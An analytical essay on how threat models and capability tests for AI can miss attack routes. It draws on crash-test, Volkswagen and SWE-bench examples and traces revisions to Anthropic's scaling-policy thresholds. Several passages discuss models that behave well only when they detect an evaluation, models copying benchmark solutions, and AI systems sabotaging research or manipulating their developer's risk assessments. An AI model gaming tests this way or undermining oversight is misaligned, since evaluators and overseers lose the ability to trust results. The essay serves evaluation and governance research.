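Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of attacks on hospitals begin with deceiving an employee, a quarter of those use the phone, and a fifth of those calls imitate a senior doctor's voice. Imitated voices then account for 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 2%, of attacks. A board member will still remember this version from a briefing. If evaluators test only this version, a model that can't produce speech will pass, even if it can write excellent fraudulent emails.

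A test needs some details to be runnable, and they cause no trouble if everyone remembers that they describe one example from a larger set of scenarios. An unlikely scenario may also deserve a test because the harm would be enormous. But it is a mistake to choose a scenario for seeming likely when it seems that way mainly because it is well told.

Publicity may encourage this mistake. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide and stroke to be about equally common causes of death, although stroke killed about 11 times as many Americans. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Across 41 causes of death, people's estimates correlated strongly with the newspapers' coverage, even after accounting for the true frequencies. The correlation does not prove that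 the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already find important.

Experience can also narrow the list of threats people consider. In a 1962 study, the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains saw no need to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. A threat model built from past incidents carries a similar risk, so Murray and colleagues added novel elements to theirs.

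How much attention a scenario gets is a poor guide to how much of the danger it represents. This doesn't mean that vivid threats are exaggerated, since people can still underestimate a scenario that is frightening and widely discussed.

### Why the authors are poor judges of the gap

A reviewer would learn little by asking the people who wrote a threat model how confident they are that it is complete. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81% of the time, but those odds would have required them to be right 99.9% of the time. A lecture on probability improved their judgement somewhat but left them overconfident.

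Specialists can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows what people with such confidence can overlook. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their electrical cables were not physically separated, and the fire damaged all five. An analyst could have listed every system and still wrongly treated them as independent. A developer can make the same mistake in a threat model by counting a filter, a monitoring system and account bans as three obstacles when all of them depend on one classifier recognising the request as dangerous.

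These findings weaken the claim in a safety case that the threat models cover the ways a model could cause harm. Outside reviewers checking that claim would do better to write their own list before reading the developer's, and then compare the two. A reviewer who reads the developer's list first is in the same position as the students with the pruned tree. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case showed that such reviewers can still spot omissions, but reading the list first probably makes them harder to see.

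The car figures don't justify a direct correction to threat models, such as doubling every expert's estimate for "other routes". Security specialists, unlike mechanics, routinely look for things that someone has deliberately hidden, and that practice may help them. But attackers, unlike the causes of a breakdown, can adapt to the people looking for them, which may make the specialists' task harder.

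### Estimating how much is missing

Nobody has a complete list of routes to check a threat model against, but two independent lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team lists *n*₁ routes, another lists *n*₂, and *m* routes appear on both lists, the estimated total is

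*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*.

Suppose one team lists 20 routes to a harm, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different routes between them, so about five are probably still missing. If only three routes appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the threat model would probably be missing about 68 of them.

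The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to think of. Real teams have read the same reports and remember the same incidents, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. It is best to treat the result as a minimum and to choose teams with different backgrounds. Two AI systems trained on much the same text might agree closely while missing the same routes, and two runs of one system would be an even weaker check. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one route, or they will repeat the students' confusion over batteries and starters.

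The car experiment would be easy to repeat with threat models. Researchers could give half of a group of security experts a full attack tree and the other half the same tree with some branches removed, then ask both halves what share of successful attacks would come by "any other route". Including AI systems as participants would show whether they notice omissions that people miss. The experiment would measure how well participants allow for routes that its designers already know about, but not for routes that are missing from the full tree too.

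## What happens when a test checks one known method

An evaluator can test only some attack routes, no matter how complete the list is, and a developer that knows which ones has a reason to work on those first. Defenders of specific, published tests say that a clear target gets manufacturers to remove real dangers, while critics expect manufacturers to get better at the test and little else. The clearest evidence comes from car crash tests, where American testers once checked the side of the car that they had not been rating.

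### The passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only the driver-side quarter of its front, as it might in a crash with a tree. The impact bypasses the car's main front structure, and most models did badly at first. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which went on to earn a good rating.

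IIHS next took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies this kind of intrusion as the main reason passengers had less protection than drivers.

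This is close to a controlled experiment, because each model is compared with itself and the two crashes differ in little except the side. IIHS also ran its older moderate-overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS explains that countries where the driver sits on the right run that test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers that sell worldwide have to protect both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and before this comparison it had tested only one side, which was the only side where the RAV4 had protection against that crash.

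The experiment covered only seven models. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between crashes. The steering column and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS reports no passenger-side results from before 2012, so the new test may have led to slightly better protection for passengers while still protecting them less than drivers.

The manufacturers may have acted in good faith. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, because many cars carry only a driver.

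In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the 13 cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure. Small SUVs are a different class of vehicle, but they improved too. In a 2018 round, five of seven earned good ratings, according to *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018). The Ford Escape was rated poor. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford had reinforced the driver's side for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side. By 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was good on both sides.

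### Real gains, mostly where someone measured

The driver-side test saved drivers' lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The underlying study, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, controlled for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Federal records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study included all frontal crashes, and the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

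IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The Institute is assessing its own tests, and its baseline is a scenario in which the share of good-rated vehicles never rose. Manufacturers would probably have made some of the improvements anyway, but even a much lower figure would strongly support specific tests.

The back seat shows the same limit as the passenger's side. For decades the moderate-overlap test had a dummy only in the driver's seat. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that when a second dummy was added behind the driver, only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating, although all 15 had earned one in the original test. In cars from 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back is 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front. IIHS's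 *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023) attributes this gap to belts and airbags that improved only in the front, not to the back seat becoming more dangerous.

A published test can improve safety a great deal, but the improvement does not reliably extend to similar cases the test leaves out. This is still a clear gain in car safety, because drivers do not choose to crash on a car's unprotected side. Attackers, however, look for weaknesses the test does not cover, and defences tested against a fixed set of attacks have tended to do worse against attackers who adapt.

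### Building to the test and cheating on it

A reinforced driver's side also protects the driver in a real crash, but Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emissions standard only in the laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

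The test always ran the same way, so the software could recognise it from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The agency wrote in its notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, that these inputs "precisely track" the federal procedure.

In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample diesel vehicles from other manufacturers. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ between the test and the road. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument, and Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that it dismissed most of the main allegations. The court held that a device is unlawful only if its purpose is to make the controls work differently when it senses the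 test. Appeals are likely, but if this interpretation stands, a large gap between test and road emissions is not enough to prove a violation, and a ban on cheating cannot make up for a test that covers too little.

AI developers can tailor a model to a test without intending to deceive anyone. A company might train its model to refuse the kinds of request that evaluators use, and the model might still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. More varied tests would reveal this. A model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation is more like Volkswagen's emissions software, though it may do this without anyone having programmed it to. Evaluators need to test such a model in conditions it cannot tell from ordinary use, because more tests of the same recognisable kind would not reveal the problem.

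### When a test rejects a correct answer

A narrow test can also fail a system that has done the task correctly. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check the fix.

The benchmark matters for safety as well as marketing because OpenAI adapted it as an evaluation for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* already warned that many of the original tests were too specific, and engineers had screened the 500 problems to remove such faults.

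They missed many. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the repair that did not matter. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair with any other name failed.
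- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The engineers reviewed only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% applies to those problems rather than the whole benchmark. That is about 82 of the 500 problems. If those can be solved only by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement may not have been real.

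OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that advice five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents with human supervision put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate review by engineers put it at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of them through lax tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects'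 histories.

In a dangerous capability test, the same fault makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose that a model can really complete half of a set of intrusion tasks, but that 30% of the tasks reject every method except the one their author had in mind. If the faulty tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, the model scores

0.50 × (1 − 0.30) = 35%.

If the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 40%, the model stays below the line although its true ability is well above it.

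The February audit's results are especially worrying for such tests because the engineers examined failures. When a model fails tasks in a dangerous capability test, people take that as reassurance, but more than half of the persistent failures in this coding benchmark involved a faulty task. The rate for biological or cyber tests could be much lower, but a developer cannot know without checking.

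Developers also have less reason to check a low danger score than a low coding score. Finding correct answers that the grader rejected would raise the coding score, but a company that wants to release a model gains nothing commercially from finding that its danger score should have been higher. Evaluators can correct for this by having experts read a sample of failed attempts before accepting a reassuring result. This review is slow, and OpenAI now uses AI agents for part of it. Using an agent is more questionable when it runs on the model being tested for danger.

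### Hidden tests

One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. Models could not see the tests in SWE-bench Verified while they worked, but the problems and their solutions were public, so developers could easily train on them by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a requirement that the task didn't state and that the model seemed to have learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it calls this resource-intensive.

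Another drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find faults in a test they cannot see. A private test containing an arbitrary function name could mislead a developer for years. A completely secret test also leaves developers without knowing what to work toward. By contrast, car makers strengthened the passenger's side once they knew IIHS might rate it.

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by publishing the range of possible tests and keeping only the selection secret. If IIHS had published both versions of the small-overlap test and chosen the side by lot, manufacturers would have had a reason to protect both, and IIHS would still have needed only one crash per model. The same idea works for more routes. If a developer has effective safeguards on eight of ten published routes and an evaluator tests three at random, the developer passes with probability

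(8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) ≈ 47%.

A developer that left two of the ten published routes unprotected would pass every time if the evaluator always tested the same three routes and the developer had protected those. If the evaluator instead drew three routes at random for each release, the developer would have only about a 5% chance of passing four times in a row without fixing the two gaps. A random draw still wouldn't test any route missing from the published ten.

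### Rotating tests

IIHS also changes its tests when they stop distinguishing good cars from bad or no longer match the crashes that kill people. According to the timeline in IIHS (2025), the Institute replaced its original side test with one that has 82% more crash energy because people were still dying in more severe crashes, and it retired its test of children's booster seats when most seats on the market earned the top rating. Several biology benchmarks no longer distinguish well between AI models for the same reason.

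Results from a new test can't be compared directly with old ones, and the new test may have faults of its own. IIHS later explained that it launched its rear-passenger test with a simpler measure, while still validating a better one, so that manufacturers would start making improvements a year sooner. It changed the scoring in 2024, and the Toyota RAV4 dropped from acceptable to marginal under the new criteria although the car was the same. Manufacturers can reasonably object to that, but waiting for a perfect test would have delayed safety improvements for passengers.

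IIHS ran the old and new side tests in parallel for a time, and an AI evaluator can do the same by giving both versions of a test to several models. The harder problem is how quickly AI tests can need replacing. The original side test lasted almost two decades, while SWE-bench Pro went from a hard test to a discredited one in less than a year. Replacing tests that often costs a lot, and hurried replacements are likely to have more faults.

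### Outside testers

In *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a Congressional Research Service note, Yacobucci (2015) explains that researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess pollution while studying diesel emissions on the road, under a contract with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. The manufacturers' own follow-up tests had found nothing, and neither had the EPA's checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year.

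They were independent and had no reason to ignore a problem, but they also measured something different. An independent laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same clean result as everyone else. Similarly, an outside evaluator who runs a developer's own questions on the developer's model can confirm the score and little more.

Outside testing is affordable for the car industry. Insurers gave the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) $600 million over the 26 years of its lives-saved study, about $23 million a year. Even so, IIHS could not crash-test every model in time for its 2018 awards. It let manufacturers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests, and occasionally audited the results.

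AI evaluators also have difficulty getting access. The West Virginia researchers could road-test a diesel car without Volkswagen's help, but an outsider needs the developer's permission to measure what an unreleased model can do without its safeguards. Because the developer can refuse or withdraw permission, it has some influence over what the outsider tests. A legal right of access would reduce that influence, but more people would then handle a dangerous model and sensitive test details.

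## How specific the AI developers' own frameworks have been, revision by revision

AI developers set most of their own safety tests through their frontier safety frameworks, which they can revise whenever they like. A revision may fix a threshold that measured the wrong thing, or it may free the company from a duty that was about to become expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation accuses the leading developers of weakening their commitments, while the developers say the revisions reflect what they are learning.

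Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good place to test these claims because the company has published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and logs its changes. The policy's record includes thresholds with exact pass marks and thresholds with none, so it shows what happened to each kind. It cannot show how other companies revise their frameworks, although Anthropic (2026) says in its post announcing version 3.0 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of the first version.

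### Five tasks and a pass mark

In the first version of its framework, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would need the stricter safeguards of level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

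The policy set an exact test for self-copying and described five tasks, each of which would take a human specialist roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to break into a deliberately flawed practice service, and another was ordinary, harmless programming. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 per try. It reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

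The threshold was cautious. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing a task within ten tries. If it has the same chance on all five tasks, and the tries are independent, it meets the threshold of three passes about 77% of the time. A model with a 5% chance on each try would still meet it about 32% of the time. Anthropic wanted an early warning because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

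The testing schedule was just as exact. Anthropic promised to test every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train the model without any improvement in methods.) The company aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the trigger could then grow at most fourfold before the next test, less than the sixfold growth needed to reach the dangerous level.

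For misuse, the same document had no tasks and no pass mark. Anthropic planned to work out which actors might attempt which attacks, then which abilities would help them, and only then what to measure. It warned of disagreements "about every layer" of this work. It said it had focused on dangers that seemed likely to arise first and for which it expected it could design reasonable assessments. That is a sensible way to start, but it can also introduce streetlight bias. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the danger that was easiest to turn into computer tasks, but had only a plan for future research on biological weapons.

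A precise pass mark can still leave the level of risk unclear. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance and company policy, objects that passing half the tasks at a 10% success rate is hard to relate to any level of risk to society. It suggests stating thresholds as an absolute increase in risk instead, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Such a threshold would make clear how much risk society is being asked to accept, but nobody could determine that risk directly from a test result.

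### Four shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
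- The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed to be more flexible and that Anthropic had to track its own compliance better.

Flexibility is a fair answer to the late evaluations, since Anthropic says the extra days improved them. It is also a fair answer to the placeholder tasks, which the company predicted in the first version would "almost certainly change substantially". One of these tasks depended on the details of Anthropic's own product, so a product update could have broken the test.

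Looser wording doesn't fix the missing techniques, though. Leaving them out could have made a model look less capable than it was, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on one hacking benchmark. The sixfold margin was a separate problem, because the company had promised something it didn't know how to measure.

The public knows about these lapses partly because the first version of the policy was so specific. Anyone can check whether a three-month deadline has passed. If the policy had called for testing "at appropriate intervals", Anthropic would have had no missed deadline to admit.

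### An argument in place of a test

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but changed how the company would decide whether a model was that dangerous. Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that the model was still far enough below each threshold.

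The change log reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the reasons. Predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic had also set an autonomy threshold so that one would be in place while it worked out what the threat was. It later decided that this level of autonomy did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

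The log also records that the regular testing interval went from three months to six and that the sixfold margin was removed. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts six months for now but warns that when models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, a developer could release a model based on tests from several months before. The post also concedes that testing every final model before release delays the release, which gives companies a reason to rush.

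Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* debated whether Anthropic had quietly moved the autonomy threshold. The conclusion was that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but had either picked a poor early-warning test or come to think the tasks very easy without saying so in its evaluation report. The exchange ended with an apology and a public correction. Evidently, even people who follow these documents closely can disagree about whether a threshold has moved.

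Version 2.2 set detailed thresholds without naming a test. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the lower threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education. Anthropic would compare what they could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding, up to a year, and no specialised expertise at the start. This specifies the actor, the resources, the harm and the comparison but leaves the attack route open, much as a design basis threat does for a nuclear site.

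The company also had to argue that it had mapped the "most likely and consequential threat models", and make a compelling case that no threat model it had left out posed substantial risk. This demanding requirement directly addressed the problem of substitute routes. It was also vague, and the 2025 review of developers' frameworks criticised a promise with the same wording.

The promise had force because Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Uncertainty was therefore a reason not to release a model without stronger safeguards, as it was with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

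Anthropic kept a current, private list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share it with government safety institutes. Keeping such a list private is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it for gaps, just as they cannot check the NRC's official description of its adversary.

### Which thieves count

A framework also describes the adversary who might steal the company's model weights, and Anthropic shortened its description when it revised its framework.

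In 2023 Anthropic said that ASL-3 security should make theft unlikely to succeed for attackers who don't work for a state, and impossible without "significant expense" for those who do. By version 2.2, Anthropic had excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it from the standard, reasoning that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase what such programmes can do.

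On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model weights. This was the last change before Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

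Anthropic justified the exclusion with its threat model. It expected a biological catastrophe to come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this was more likely to happen because someone found a way to defeat the safeguards than because someone stole the model's weights. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they would add little to the risk.

This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the weights. A single employee who published them would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome the company feared. The American nuclear regulator faced a similar choice and kept the violent insider in its official description of the adversary despite the industry's objections. The reason Anthropic gave concerned the threat rather than cost, and it said it would still guard against employees without access to the weights. But the insiders with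 access matter most for theft, and the company removed them from the standard days before it had to comply.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. In explaining the change, the company says its preset thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Several times, a model had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained unsure whether the model had passed it.

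Biology is its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". The models pass most of the quick tests, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but doesn't show that it is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question.

The ambiguity also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped to do so with evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it could say only that it was unsure and had added safeguards as a precaution, which turned out to be a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

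The difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold does not alone explain why the thresholds failed, because under version 2.2 Anthropic would treat an uncertain case as though the model had crossed. This worked for ASL-3 because, Anthropic reports, the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It would not work as well at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concludes that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic might have to stop if it had to give every doubtful model that kind of protection.

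Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting its policy: the ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company can hardly meet alone. Only the first concerns how specific the policy was. Anthropic also notes that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

The new version therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that Anthropic does not commit to these recommendations unilaterally or unconditionally, and that the old policy presented some of them as unilateral commitments.

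Three versions show how the treatment of competitors changed:

- In 2023 Anthropic measured danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. It said in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk from its own acceptable. It allowed for loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency.
- In 2025 another footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.
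- In 2026 comparison with competitors became part of the main text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

A serious argument for this is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. But that argument is about strategy and doesn't depend on having learned that the earlier thresholds were in the wrong place. Lyman complained that the NRC's proposal kept the description of the attacker but weakened what the operator had to achieve. Version 3.0 similarly weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold.

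In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the company chooses which threats to assess, describe those threats, present the evidence about each model, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's policy, must both approve it. An outsider can learn more from such a report than from a statement that a model is at level 2. The company admits that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is.

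### Doubling the rate of progress

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than any other, and the wordings are easy to compare.

Version 2.2 had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which the policy quantified as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. Effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year over that period (4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and 3-fold from improvements after training), so the higher level meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

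On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. By April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) no longer included the lower level, which was based on the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold required either that models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to about five times the cost, or that progress had sped up dramatically. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add an earlier threshold that is easier to measure.

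Crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. In place of that level, the new policy has a separate row for AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage important work, and requires risk reports to cover them. If sabotage was what Anthropic feared from an automated junior researcher, the new row addresses that danger more directly and doesn't depend on which job the model can do. The change looks like a fix, though the timing was convenient for Anthropic.

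Version 3.1 also clarified what version 3.0 had meant by compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic explained that it meant AI systems were improving twice as fast. The difference is large, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means they improve 81-fold in that time.

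In July, version 3.4 added a second baseline for the doubling. The April text compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July text also requires progress to be double the fastest rate the company had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

The figures in this example are invented. Without help from AI, models would now improve fourfold a year, because the easy gains are used up. The fastest sustained rate in the past was ninefold a year. With AI doing much of the research, models actually improve 20-fold a year.

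| Version | Improvement needed in a year | Is 20-fold enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2026) | 4² = 16-fold | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | 4² = 16-fold and 9² = 81-fold | No |

The July text also makes the threshold harder to reach by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady and never run away, so the new wording is better for that one danger. But Anthropic's policy also gives another reason to worry about automated research: AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments and might manipulate it. That danger grows with the share of the work AI does, so the threshold specifies a speedup that this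 harm doesn't require.

Anthropic must also obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, so making the threshold harder to reach delays that requirement. Version 3.2 had partly offset this in April by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review at any time.

### A new definition of a new weapon

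Version 3.3 (May 2026) rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-2. Version 3.4 did not change the threshold, so comparing the April and July texts shows what version 3.3 changed.

| | April 2026 (version 3.1) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" create or obtain and deploy weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
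| Who uses it | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much of the work | Not stated | From design to dissemination |
| How bad the result could be | "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

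Under the new text, fewer kinds of help from a model count, but a wider range of harm does. A model that halved the time a weapons programme needs, but could not replace the programme's leading specialist, might have counted as significant help in April but no longer does. A weapon that could cause a pandemic as harmful as COVID-19 now qualifies, whereas in April the harm had to be far greater.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the change to the CB-2 threshold in RSP v3.3 as a clarification of what it had always meant, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic believes its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that reviewers or regulators may disagree.

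Anthropic's old arguments carry over if they showed that a model gave no significant help with any such weapon, since that model certainly could not replace an expert. An argument showing only that the model could not help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 is incomplete, because the new threshold also covers less extreme weapons. Each past case needs to be checked for this gap.

The new wording makes a better test than "significantly help" because it gives evaluators a comparison to run. They could give the model to a team of recent PhDs and compare the team's work with that of a team that includes one of the few hundred leading specialists. Naming 2023 as the baseline also keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better models.

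The new wording assumes that every route requires scarce expertise. If so, a model that can't replace that expertise can't make much difference, and the threshold is set at a step nobody can avoid. But Smith and colleagues found that nobody knows which stage of weapons development is the greatest bottleneck. A team that already has its specialist may be short of time or keep failing at production. A model that solved those problems would contribute to the same harm without reaching the threshold.

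The change may have affected a decision within weeks. When Anthropic decided in June that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, it also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The April wording had used "significantly help" as the test of capability. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed that older threshold, because the help would also have had to extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

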